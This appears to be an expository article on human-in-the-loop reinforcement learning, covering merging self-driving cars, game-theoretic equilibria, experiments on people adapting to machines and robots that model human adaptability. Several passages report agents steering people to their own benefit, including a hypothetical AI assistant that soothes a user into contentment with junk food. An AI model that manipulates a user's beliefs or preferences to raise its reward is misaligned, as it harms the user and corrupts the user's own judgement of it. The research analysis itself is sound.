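# Model-based human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: predicting how people respond to a learning agent

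## What it means to put a model of the person inside the learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In model-based human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, the agent shares its task with a person and chooses its actions using a model that predicts what the person will do, including how they will respond to the agent. Researchers have studied this problem mostly with cars, robot arms, cooperative games, recommender systems and chatbots, and the simplest example is a car merging into traffic.

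A self-driving car's best plan can change with its prediction of how a human driver will respond, even when the road and the goal stay the same. Suppose the car has to move left before its lane ends, and a human driver occupies the space it needs. If the car's planner predicts that the driver will keep the same speed and lane whatever the car does, any move left ends in a collision, so the best plan is to wait and merge behind. If it predicts that the driver will brake a little once the car starts to move over, the best plan is to merge ahead, because the car's own movement will open the gap.

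Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that anticipates other drivers braking in response to the car, arguing that a car's actions affect other drivers whether or not its planner accounts for this. Cars that instead predict fixed paths for other drivers can get stuck. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes cars that never get to merge onto a highway, or that get stuck at four-way stops, because they treat people as obstacles to avoid. Assuming that everyone will brake would be no better. In the simulations of *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), the car merged ahead of a driver modelled as cautious and behind one modelled as aggressive, who it predicted would probably not yield.

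### The terms

The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for the decision. For the merging car, this is the positions and speeds of both vehicles and the distance left in the lane. An *action* is whatever the agent can choose at one step, such as steering left or easing off the accelerator. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The *reward* is a number given at each step, high for progress and very low for a crash, and the agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward. The *horizon* is the number of steps that total covers.

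Designers often use a soft horizon instead. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, equates γ = 0.95 with a horizon of about two seconds when each step lasts a tenth of a second. With that setting, a driver's braking counts in the car's sum of rewards, but what the driver will think of self-driving cars next month has practically no weight.

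Together these make a *Markov decision process*, consisting of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In many problems the agent sees only part of the state, which makes the process a *partially observable* Markov decision process. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (Kruse, Yel and colleagues, 2022) models highway merging this way. A driver's willingness to cooperate can't be observed directly, so it is the hidden part of the state, and the planner continually updates a probability distribution over it, called a *belief state*. Finding the exactly optimal policy for such a problem is computationally intractable in most realistic cases, so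 working planners approximate it.

There are two broad ways to find a good policy. A *model-free* method adjusts the policy, or its estimates of what each action is worth, directly from experience, without representing how the world works. A *model-based* method learns T and R, or receives them from a designer, and computes a policy from them by planning or by practice in simulation. Model-free methods can need very many interactions, which matters when each one takes up someone's time or puts someone at risk. If a person shares the task, the transition function has to cover the person as well. The *human model* is the part of the planner or simulator that predicts what the person will do, given the situation and the agent's behaviour.

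### The person who acts and the person who labels

"Human in the loop" more often means that people serve as oracles who label data, or as sources of domain knowledge, according to *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits that description, because people rate or compare an agent's outputs and the agent trains on those judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) places it within a wider family of methods in which a teacher sends signals to the learner without carrying out the task.

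The merging driver is in the loop in another sense because she acts in the same world as the car, for her own reasons, and behaves differently because the car is there. Her braking changes the next state, whereas a labeller's verdict changes only what the agent learns. The car will also encounter drivers for as long as it is in use, while labellers may no longer be needed after training. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) divides human involvement into instruction (telling the agent what to do), evaluation (telling it how well it is doing) and cooperation, which covers more general interaction, such as a person and an agent solving a problem together. The driver is closest to the cooperative case, although nobody has asked her to cooperate and her goal may compete with the car's.

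The distinction between labelling and acting is blurry. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose a model in which a labeller's preferences depend partly on what the labeller believes the agent can do. If they are right, an agent whose behaviour changes those beliefs also changes the labels it will receive, so it needs some kind of model even of a person who only provides labels.

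### Three things an agent may predict about a person

A *response* is what a person does within one interaction because of what the agent does or seems about to do. A driver who brakes when a car edges over is responding, even if she learns nothing from it and drives the same way the next day.

*Adaptation* is a lasting change in how the person behaves, caused by experience with the agent. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, give the example of somebody steering a robot arm for the first time to throw away rubbish or stir a pot of soup. The early movements are jerky because the person does not expect the arm to lag behind the joystick. After a while the person allows for the lag, so a model fitted to the first five minutes would predict the wrong commands an hour later.

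The agent may also change what the person believes or wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly but sincerely content. The paper uses *cognitive state* for whatever affects a person's evaluation of what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. By changing Alice's cognitive state, the assistant has also changed the standard by which she judges it.

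That last feature is the reason for separating cognitive change from adaptation, even though the two overlap heavily in practice. The person with the robot arm adapts because their belief about the arm's inertia has changed. Cognitive change can also be quick. Dragan describes a robot arm that exaggerates its reach to the right so that an onlooker realises sooner which of two bottles it is going for, a change of belief that takes a second or two. An engineer can predict adaptation from behaviour alone, by fitting a curve to how a user's commands shift from one session to the next, but can't tell from a curve of Alice's orders whether she is better off.

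Research has covered these kinds of change unevenly. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works and found that 23 used a single-shot design that recorded no adaptation by either side. Only 11 observed people beyond a single episode, and 7 studied adaptation in both directions. These proportions are a rough guide because the review aimed to catalogue mechanisms, not to measure how often each is studied. They are consistent with the criticism in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) that current systems do too little to support mutual adaptation, and that success at the immediate task can hide a user's lasting misconceptions or excessive dependence.

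### Noisy rationality

To predict a person at all, the planner needs some rule that connects what people want to what they do. Perfect rationality is too brittle for this, since a single odd move would then count as impossible. The common substitute is *noisy rationality*, also known as the Boltzmann model: people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value,

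P(u) ∝ exp(Q(u)).

Here u is a human action and Q(u) is its value to the person, which is the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. Dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials turns them into probabilities.

Suppose making room is worth 1 to the driver and holding speed is worth 0. The exponentials are about 2.72 and 1, so she makes room with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%, and holds her speed with probability 27%. Only the difference between the values matters, so values of 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. A difference of 0.2 gives about 55% and 45%, and a difference of 4 gives about 98% and 2%. Many versions of the formula divide the values by a temperature. At a low temperature the person almost always takes the best action, and at a high one the choice is close to random.

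The car's best choice can depend on the driver's less likely action. If a completed merge earns the car a reward of 1, an aborted merge earns −2, and waiting earns 0, then the expected reward for merging is 0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 2 = 0.19, and the car should merge. If an aborted merge earns −3 instead, the expected reward falls to −0.08 and the car should wait, even though the driver is just as likely to make room. A human model therefore has to get the probabilities roughly right, not just the most likely action.

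The formula is easy to compute with and leaves every action possible, but it oversimplifies human psychology. In a position paper, Lindner and El-Assady object that people are far from unbiased, and that most human models in the field are static, while real users gain knowledge and lose energy or motivation over time. For example, a driver who hasn't checked her mirror will hold her speed even if she would have liked to make room. The formula can explain this only as random noise or as a preference for holding speed, and both explanations are wrong.

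### Inverse reinforcement learning

The calculation above assumed that the driver's values were known. In practice they have to be estimated, and the standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. It starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. For each candidate reward function, the noisy-rationality formula gives the probability of what the person did, and Bayes' rule shifts belief towards the candidates that made that behaviour likely.

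A driver might be considerate, valuing making room at 1 and holding speed at 0, or aggressive, with those values reversed. If the two are equally likely at first, seeing her make room once raises the probability that she is considerate to 73%, and seeing her do so twice in independent encounters raises it to 88%. Real applications replace these two candidates with a continuous family of reward functions, typically defined by weights on features such as speed or distance from other cars. Sadigh and colleagues obtained their driver's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning.

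The estimate is only as good as the assumption about how the person was behaving. Learning from demonstrations works best when they are close to optimal, but Lindner and El-Assady point out that people often can't demonstrate a task that well. Even experts may mislead if they know that somebody is learning from them. Dragan compares two demonstrations in a small world with two equally good goals. An expert walks straight to the nearer one, and an observing robot has trouble inferring that the other is just as valuable. A teacher visits both, collecting reward less efficiently in order to show where it is. A robot that mistakes teaching for ordinary performance, or the reverse, will draw the wrong conclusion even if its data are accurate.

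### Why the person is not ordinary scenery

When a person reacts only to the present situation, her behavior needs no special treatment, even though she responds to the agent. The human model is P(u | s, a), the probability that she does u in state s when the agent does a. Averaging over u gives an ordinary transition function, so the problem is still a standard Markov decision process.

But people remember, and they form expectations. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) write the human policy as a function of the current state and the history of states and robot actions. The agent's policy, π, produced that history. So the quantity to predict is closer to P(u | s, a, π), and when a training step changes π, the person may come to act differently in the same state.

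If a fleet of self-driving cars always waits, drivers who meet the cars every day learn that they never need to make room. Engineers who fit a human model to records of these encounters will find that drivers hardly ever yield. If they later deploy a policy that merges firmly anyway, the old records will be a poor guide to how drivers respond, for two reasons. First, the records contain few moments when a car began to move over, so they hold little evidence about the response to that move. This thin coverage also occurs with the physical environment. For example, a robot that has never driven on ice has no data on ice. Second, drivers change their habits as they get used to the firmer cars, so even a complete record of how they treated the old fleet would describe people who no longer drive that way. This second problem is specific to people, since a new driving policy doesn't change how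 slippery ice is.

*On-policy data* is collected while the agent follows the policy now being trained. Data from any other behaviour is *off-policy*. In a fixed environment, off-policy data can be good evidence about the transition function, provided it covers the relevant states and actions. But when a person adapts to the agent, each policy update may make some of that data outdated, which is why on-policy data is important.

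The Markov framework can, in principle, handle people who react only to their history with the agent. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the state can always be enlarged to include the entire past. But that state grows with every step, and Nikolaidis and colleagues call the resulting optimisation intractable unless the planner assumes that people recall only recent events. The enlarged state would also miss expectations that come from elsewhere, such as a news report about self-driving cars. For cases like Alice's, Carroll and colleagues add that including her cognitive state in the state of the world leaves open which of her successive preferences the agent ought to serve.

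### The order of the work

Designers of such an agent first choose a human model, for instance a noisily rational driver with unknown preferences. They then gather interaction data and fit the model to it. Before relying on the fit, they need to check what the data leave undetermined. A driver who held her speed may have been aggressive or may not have seen the car, and an aggressive driver will react differently to a horn than an inattentive one. Next, the designers train the policy on the fitted model and test it with real people, since a simulated driver built from the same model would have the same errors. If the new policy changes how people behave, they need more data, so modellers often alternate between learning and planning. Finally, they examine which of people's actions, beliefs or preferences the policy changes, and whether it scores higher for doing so. They need a trained policy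 to examine this, but the choice of reward and horizon will already have determined much of the result.

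## Modelling the response within a single interaction

Once a driver's reward function has been estimated with inverse reinforcement learning, a planner can predict how she will react to a merge that nobody has tried on her. It works out which actions would earn her the most reward if the autonomous car behaved in a given way. Sadigh and colleagues modelled the driver this way in their 2016 work on merging cars.

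### Planning against a best response

Let u_R stand for the sequence of controls that the robot car plans over its horizon, u_H for the driver's controls over the same steps, and x₀ for the present state. The car has a total reward R_R and the driver has a total reward R_H, and each depends on what both of them do. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver gives her best response to the car's plan:

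u_H*(x₀, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

"Argmax" means the choice that makes the expression largest. The second problem contains the first, so for every plan the car considers, the computer solves the driver's problem, inserts the answer, and scores the plan on the combined outcome. For example, it predicts that the driver will hold her speed if the car stays in its lane and brake if the car moves over.

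A more complete model would also let the driver try to influence the car, with each side anticipating what the other anticipates. In her doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) avoids this full game because it is intractable when states and actions are continuous, and because people tend not to play the equilibrium of such games in everyday tasks. The simplified version is an underactuated system, one that moves in more ways than the controller can command directly. The planner steers its own car directly but moves the other car only through the driver's reaction.

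Sadigh assumes noisy rationality when fitting the driver's reward function to recorded driving, but plans as if the driver always chooses the action with the highest reward. With the driver who makes room 73% of the time, the planner would treat her making room as certain, and would merge even when the risk of an aborted merge makes waiting the better choice. This simplification reduces computation, because the planner has to compute only one response to each plan instead of a distribution of responses.

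### The gradient of a response

A plan is a long list of numbers, so the computer can't try every possibility. It starts from one plan and improves it by following the gradient, which measures how much the car's reward would change with a small change in each control. Part of that change is direct, such as the penalty for steering harder. The rest comes from the driver's reaction, and computing it requires calculating how her best response changes with the plan. Sadigh does this by implicit differentiation, which avoids solving the driver's optimization problem again for every small change.

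At her best response, no small change in the driver's own controls can raise her reward, so the slope is zero:

∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H*(u_R).

This holds for every plan u_R, so the left-hand side stays at zero as u_R varies. The plan affects it directly and also by moving u_H*. Differentiating with respect to u_R therefore gives two terms that must cancel:

R_HH · (du_H*/du_R) + R_HR = 0.

R_HH contains the second derivatives of the driver's reward with respect to her own controls, and measures how sharply her reward falls as she departs from her best action. R_HR contains the mixed second derivatives, and measures how far the car's controls shift her incentives. Rearranging gives

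du_H*/du_R = −(R_HH)⁻¹ R_HR.

A driver responds strongly if the car changes her incentives a lot, or if she is nearly indifferent between her own options. The full gradient of the car's reward is then

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (du_H*/du_R)ᵀ ∂R_R/∂u_H,

where the raised T transposes the matrix so that the dimensions match. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle keeps only the first term.

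The derivation requires smooth rewards and an invertible R_HH, and it describes only small changes. A driver who could either brake and drop behind or accelerate and pass has two separate good options. A slight movement by the car may switch her from one to the other, and a derivative can't capture that jump. The method is fast in smooth cases. Sadigh combines it with a quasi-Newton search, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, and reports planning in close to real time.

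### An invented example with one number each

Suppose the driver chooses a speed h and would prefer h = 1. The car chooses r, the distance it edges towards her lane, and the further it edges over, the less she likes driving fast. Her reward is R_H = −(h − 1)² − rh. The car's reward is R_R = −h − r², which is higher when she drives slower and lower when the car edges further over. The numbers are made up.

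Setting the slope of the driver's reward to zero gives −2(h − 1) − r = 0, so her best response is h* = 1 − r/2. With R_HH = −2 and R_HR = −1, the gradient formula also gives dh*/dr = −1/2, so each unit of edging over slows her by half a unit.

If the car treats the driver's speed as fixed at 1, edging over only lowers its reward, so it chooses r = 0 and scores −1. If it anticipates her response, it maximises −(1 − r/2) − r², which gives r = 1/4. The driver then slows to 0.875 and the car scores −0.9375, a gain of 0.0625. Her own reward falls from 0 to about −0.23, a loss almost four times the car's gain if the two rewards share a scale. Her loss does not affect the car's choice, because the car uses R_H only to predict her behaviour.

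### What the cars did

In Sadigh and colleagues' driving work, this kind of planning produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver, either to slow the driver down or to reach its own goal sooner. It blocked two lanes so that the driver moved to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly, and the driver went first.

The planner reverses the car because going first becomes the driver's best response once the car is further from the junction. The planner contains no model of gestures, even though the manoeuvre looks like a polite one. The same best-response calculation produces the blocked lanes.

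Sadigh and colleagues tested these predictions by having people drive the other car. Their results suggest that the robot can cause the changes in human driving that it plans for. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues found that a car planning this way was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. They also extended the planner so that the car could probe what type of driver it faced.

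These results are better evidence that a car can influence a driver than that the driver computes a best response. A driver who brakes in alarm when a car cuts in may brake at the same moment as one who has considered the car's whole plan. The two would behave differently in other situations, such as when the car begins to merge and then hesitates.

### Four ways a game can settle

*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this work, describes the model as a two-player leader–follower game. The invented example can illustrate three of the game-theory terms for the outcome of such a game and the main alternatives.

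In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither party can gain by changing only its own action. In the example this is r = 0 and h = 1, because edging over makes the car worse off at any fixed speed. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one party, the leader, chooses its action knowing that the other will then choose its own best response. If the car leads, this is r = 1/4 and h = 0.875.

In a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium* the leader commits to a policy, a rule that ties its action to the follower's action. Suppose the car adopts the rule r = 2(h − 0.5), so it edges over further the faster she drives. Her best speed is now 0.5, at which the car does not edge over. The car scores −0.5, better than the −0.9375 it scored by leading with a single action, and the driver's reward is −0.25. The car does not have to carry out its threat, but the threat works only if the driver knows the rule or can discover it.

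The fourth outcome is the *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*, in which each party correctly conjectures how the other's action will change when its own does. Each party's policy is the best one given its conjecture.

Evidence about which outcome people reach is mixed. Sadigh remarks that people seldom follow Nash equilibria in daily life, but in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) found that pairs of people playing physical versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game mostly reached Nash solutions. When one person played both roles, using one hand for each, the solutions were cooperative. Physical tasks give immediate feedback on effort, which may make a best response easier to find than in a verbal puzzle or at a junction.

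### Three experiments on who ends up leading

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested all four outcomes on people. They recruited participants online, with a different group of 20 for each experiment. A participant moved a cursor from side to side, which set a number h, while a computer chose a number m that the participant could not see. A rectangle on the screen showed the participant's current cost, and the only instruction was to keep it as small as possible. The two costs were

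c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125 for the person, and

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm for the machine.

The researchers picked these numbers so that each theoretical outcome falls at a different point. Putting those points into the formulas gives each party's costs below, where lower is better.

| Outcome | Person's h | Machine's m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
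| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's own optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action during each 40-second trial by gradient descent, moving m a fraction α of the way towards h at every update. Each participant played two trials at each of seven values of α from 0 to 1, in random order. At α = 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and people's actions clustered near the Nash point. At α = 1 it copied the person's every action, and play settled near the Stackelberg point with the person leading. People did better against the faster machine because it always followed them, which let them lead.

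The Nash half of this result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had fixed the machine at its own part of the Nash equilibrium and participants needed only to find the best reply to a constant action. The movement towards the Stackelberg point is more informative, because changing the machine's speed would not have changed where play settled if people had also been adjusting by simple gradient descent.

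In the second experiment, the machine built a model of the person. It now chose its action m with a linear policy, m = Lh plus a constant, where h is the person's action. Trials came in pairs that differed only in the constant, and the machine compared the person's typical action in the two trials to estimate how h changed with m. It then adopted the slope L that would be best if the estimate were right, and repeated the process ten times. The machine began with L = 1. In theory, h should then fall by 0.2 for each unit rise in m, and the machine should raise L to about 1.17. The person's policy changes in response, so the machine has to estimate again.

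Play moved from the person-led Stackelberg point towards consistent conjectures. The shift in the slopes was statistically significant, but the shift in the actions was not. The movement benefited the person at the machine's expense, even though the machine's estimates of the person did not differ significantly from the theoretical values. Each estimate was right for the policy the machine was using when it collected it, but the person's response changed when the machine then changed its policy.

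In the third experiment, Chasnov and colleagues removed the model. The machine instead ran paired trials with different slopes L, measured which slope gave it the lower cost, and moved L slightly in that direction. Over ten rounds, play shifted to the machine's optimum at (0, 0), the reverse Stackelberg point, and the machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the best possible value.

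The reason lies in the person's side of the game. Against a machine that plays m = Lh, the person's cost is lowest at

h = (22L − 10) / (35L² − 50L + 75).

With L = 1 this is 0.2, and with L = 5/11 it is exactly 0, where the machine's cost is lowest. The participant can therefore make the rectangle as small as possible, without making a mistake, and still finish at the machine's optimum. To reach this result without estimating what the person wanted, the machine needed to know its own cost function, observe the person's actions and try slightly different policies on that person.

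Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the comparison. In theory, the person's cost rises from 0.080 at the starting point to 0.096, but both parties do better than at the Nash equilibrium, where the person's cost would be 0.144. With 20 participants, a result may be some way from a prediction without differing significantly from it, and the slopes in the third experiment did end significantly away from the predicted 5/11. The participants were also trying to minimise a cost that the researchers had assigned to them, in an exercise lasting 10 to 14 minutes. People with their own goals might notice that a partner is steering them and resist.

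Other controllers do estimate the person's cost function during the interaction. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten participants did a tracking task with a robot, alternating between a minute of active effort and a minute of passivity. The controller's estimate of how much they cared about position rose to a plateau within about 15 seconds of activity and fell quickly once they stopped. A designer can use such an estimate to protect the person's interests, but the machine in Chasnov's third experiment calculated nothing that represented the person's loss.

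### Does the person know the plan?

The best response u_H*(x₀, u_R) depends on the car's entire plan, including steps it has not yet taken, but a real driver sees only what has happened so far. If the car plans to drift for half a second and then cut across, the model may predict that the driver brakes immediately, before the car starts to cut across.

Replanning reduces the problem. Sadigh's car carries out only the first step of its plan, observes the new state, and plans again. If the driver has not braked as predicted, the next plan starts from her actual speed. The part of the plan she cannot see is also short. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) makes the same best-response assumption, and its simulations use a horizon of ten steps of a tenth of a second each, so the driver has to guess only one second ahead. People make a similar guess when they see a car drift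 towards the lane markings and expect it to continue.

Chasnov's experiments also give the assumption some support, since people found good responses to a machine whose actions were hidden from them. But they had 20 or 40 seconds per trial and a display that continuously showed their cost, whereas a driver who gets cut off has one attempt and no such display.

Replanning also can't undo a mistaken first step. Once the car has moved into a gap because it predicted that the driver would brake, a new plan can only choose the best action from that position. The freedom to replan also weakens the commitment that gives a leader its advantage. In the invented example, once the driver has slowed to 0.875 in expectation of r = 1/4, the car would do better not to edge over. If it changes its plan, a driver who often meets such cars has less reason to slow down for them, though lasting changes in the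 person are a separate topic.

The planner also assumes that the driver never tries to influence the car. Chasnov's first experiment gives reason to doubt this, because people ended up leading when their partner reacted quickly, and a car that replans ten times a second reacts quickly. A driver who keeps rolling forward may find that the car gives way each time, while the planner would go on predicting that she is about to brake.

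Sadigh tests how much such errors matter by setting a bound on how far a real driver may depart from the learned reward function, then searching within that bound for human actions that would lead to a collision. The search found some in a driving example, so a plan that is best for the modelled driver can be dangerous with a driver who differs only moderately from the model.

### Charging the car for the trouble it causes

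Even a perfectly accurate response model doesn't solve the problem in the invented example, where the car gained a little and the driver lost much more. Sun and colleagues noticed the same tendency in planners of this type. Cars that only predicted what people would do and kept out of their way had driven too cautiously to take advantage of them, but cars that anticipated people's responses began to cut them off and to inch forward at intersections to go first.

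Their remedy leaves the human model alone and changes what the car optimises. In terms of costs, where lower is better, the car minimises

C_R = C_self + λ · max{0, C_H − C_alt}.

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed and comfort. C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, C_alt is her cost in some alternative situation, and λ sets how much her inconvenience counts. The car's total cost rises if its plan makes her worse off than in the alternative, but doesn't fall if the plan makes her better off. Sun and colleagues justify this by prospect theory, a psychological theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. They also considered adding the driver's whole cost to the car's, but this would penalise the car for inconvenience it had not caused and might make it too cautious.

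In the invented example, suppose the alternative is a road without the car, where the driver's reward would be 0. With λ = 1/4, the car edges over by about 0.13 instead of 0.25. This reduces the driver's loss from 0.23 to 0.13 and lowers the car's own reward only slightly, from −0.9375 to about −0.951. When λ is 1/2 or more, the car stays where it is.

The simulated cars behaved similarly. A selfish car merged close in front of the driver and made her brake. As λ rose, the gap grew until she could keep her speed. When she started out slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind her. In another scenario, a selfish car turned left in front of an oncoming driver and forced her to brake, while a courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection for her to pass.

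The baseline used to measure how much a car inconveniences a driver can decide who goes first. Sun and colleagues tried three baselines: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help the driver, or the car carries on as before. All three led to the same result in the lane change and the left turn, but not when a driver wanted to turn right in front of a car coming from her left. Under the first two, the courteous car slowed to let her in. Under the third, she would have had to wait anyway, so going first caused her no extra inconvenience, and the car satisfied the formula without giving up anything. Data about drivers cannot show which baseline is fair.

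Sun and colleagues also fitted their model to NGSIM, a set of recorded trajectories of real drivers, and found that including the courtesy term brought its predictions significantly closer to what the drivers did. So drivers appear to give some weight to the trouble they cause one another. The original human model does not account for a driver who makes room out of consideration, because its reward function includes only her own speed and safety.

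The simulations show what the courtesy term does when the car's model of the driver is correct, because the car has access to her cost function and assumes that she responds optimally. With real people, the term would penalise only the inconvenience that the car's model includes. If being cut off frightens somebody and the model counts only braking and lost speed, the term leaves out the fright. It also leaves out anything that happens after the one-second horizon, such as the driver arriving late because she had to let three cars in.

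## Modelling how a person adapts over time

People change how they behave as they interact repeatedly with the same partner, and a robot that works with someone for weeks can gain by causing some of that change. A planner that predicts best responses ignores this change, treating a driver who meets the same car every morning as if each meeting were her first. To plan for the change, the robot needs a rule that connects what happens in one round to how the person behaves in the next, and the simplest such rule has one unknown parameter.

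### A probability of switching

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed the *bounded-memory adaptation model* in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. They illustrated it with a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The pair have to turn the table so that one of them faces the door. They are more likely to succeed if the robot faces it, because its sensor then has a clear view of the exit. The person doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way. When the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

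The model assumes that the person follows one of a few complete plans, in this case clockwise or anticlockwise. At each step she looks back over the last k steps and notes which plan the robot has mostly followed. If it differs from hers, she switches to it with probability a, her *adaptability*, and otherwise keeps her own. The model also includes a small probability of unexpected actions. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) justifies the limit on memory with Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people often lack the time and mental capacity to make perfectly rational decisions.

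The robot starts with no information about a new person's a, the probability that she switches plans after a disagreement, so it assigns equal probability to five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If she sticks to her plan after a disagreement, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − a and rescales the results to sum to 1. The five probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the average value of a falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If she switches instead, the average rises to 0.75. The probabilities don't change while the two agree, because agreement provides no evidence about a.

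Since the robot can see everything except a, the problem is a *mixed-observability* Markov decision process, a kind of partially observable process that is quicker to solve. The table task had 3,670 states, with 734 visible situations for each of the five values of a. An approximate solver computed the whole policy in advance, so during the task the robot only had to update its belief about a and look up an action.

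### Insist or give way

A person's adaptability affects the robot's choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose a robot and a person repeat a task for 10 rounds. Each round earns 10 points if both follow the robot's plan, 6 if both follow the person's, and 0 if they disagree. A robot that follows the person's plan from the start earns 60 points in total.

If the robot insists, the first round is a disagreement and earns nothing. After each disagreement the person switches with probability a, and once she has switched she stays with the robot's plan. By round t she has had t − 1 chances to switch, so the robot expects to earn

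10 × Σ [1 − (1 − a)^(t−1)], summed from t = 2 to t = 10.

This comes to about 80 when a = 0.5 and about 35 when a = 0.1. It equals 60 when a is near 0.23, so the robot should insist if the person is more adaptable than that and give way if they are less adaptable.

The threshold depends on how long the robot and the person will work together. With three rounds, insisting is worthwhile only if a is above about 0.83, because there is little time to recover the loss from the first disagreement. With 100 rounds, the threshold drops to about 0.02, so the robot should insist with almost anybody. The calculation does not include how the person feels about dozens of rounds of obstruction.

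When the robot doesn't know a, it can do better than either fixed choice by responding to what the person does. Suppose a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, and the robot can see at the start of each round which plan the person has taken up. Insisting throughout earns 57.4 on average, slightly less than giving way immediately. Insisting in the first two rounds, then giving way from the third if the person still hasn't switched plans, earns about 66. Someone who has refused twice probably has a = 0.1, so insisting again would earn less on average than giving way.

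In the actual model, the person and the robot choose at the same moment, so if the robot gives way just as the person switches, they disagree again with their roles reversed. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues used a memory of one step and found that the person and robot swapped plans back and forth in 23% of the samples. When a person went back to her original plan, the robot wrongly counted this as adaptation, because it had just followed that plan itself. With a memory of three steps, the robot could recognise that she was returning to her own plan.

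### Carrying a table with three kinds of robot

For the main experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants chose how they wanted to turn a simulated table and then clicked buttons to turn it. The researchers told them that the table was already slightly rotated towards the worse position, to make that position seem more convenient. They excluded anyone who preferred the robot's plan from the beginning, which left 69 participants. Each participant worked with one of three robots.

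A *fixed* robot always turned the table its own way, so participants had to follow it to finish. The *mutually adaptive* robot used the bounded-memory model. The third robot used *cross-training*, in which the person and the robot swap roles for a round so the person can demonstrate what the robot should do.

By the final round, 13 of the 23 people with the mutually adaptive robot (57%) had moved to its plan, against 6 of the 23 who cross-trained (26%, p = 0.036). The difference is less surprising given that cross-training teaches the robot to carry out the plan the person demonstrates, even if it is the worse one. Still, the result shows that many people will drop an initial preference when a robot keeps to its own plan for a few steps, at least when the preference is weak and they have nothing at stake.

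The researchers also expected people to trust the adaptive robot more than the fixed one. They did, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some participants who refused to adapt to the fixed robot complained about it, and one called it "stubborn". Several who did adapt invented reasons for the robot's behaviour, such as a lack of room to turn the other way. The adaptive robot earned reward only for reaching one of the two final positions. It gave way to stubborn partners because disagreement delayed that reward, so any gain in trust was a side effect.

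Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) ran two follow-up experiments in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*. They suspected that people who had refused to adapt would come to trust a robot that gave way to them, and so be more willing to adapt later. An experiment in which 43 people carried the table repeatedly did not support this. In the other experiment, 58 people carried the table and also had to pass a robot in a corridor. Those who had not adapted at the table were less likely to adapt in the corridor. Adaptability, *a*, therefore seems to be partly a trait that people carry between tasks, which would let a robot start with a better estimate of *a* for someone it has met in another task.

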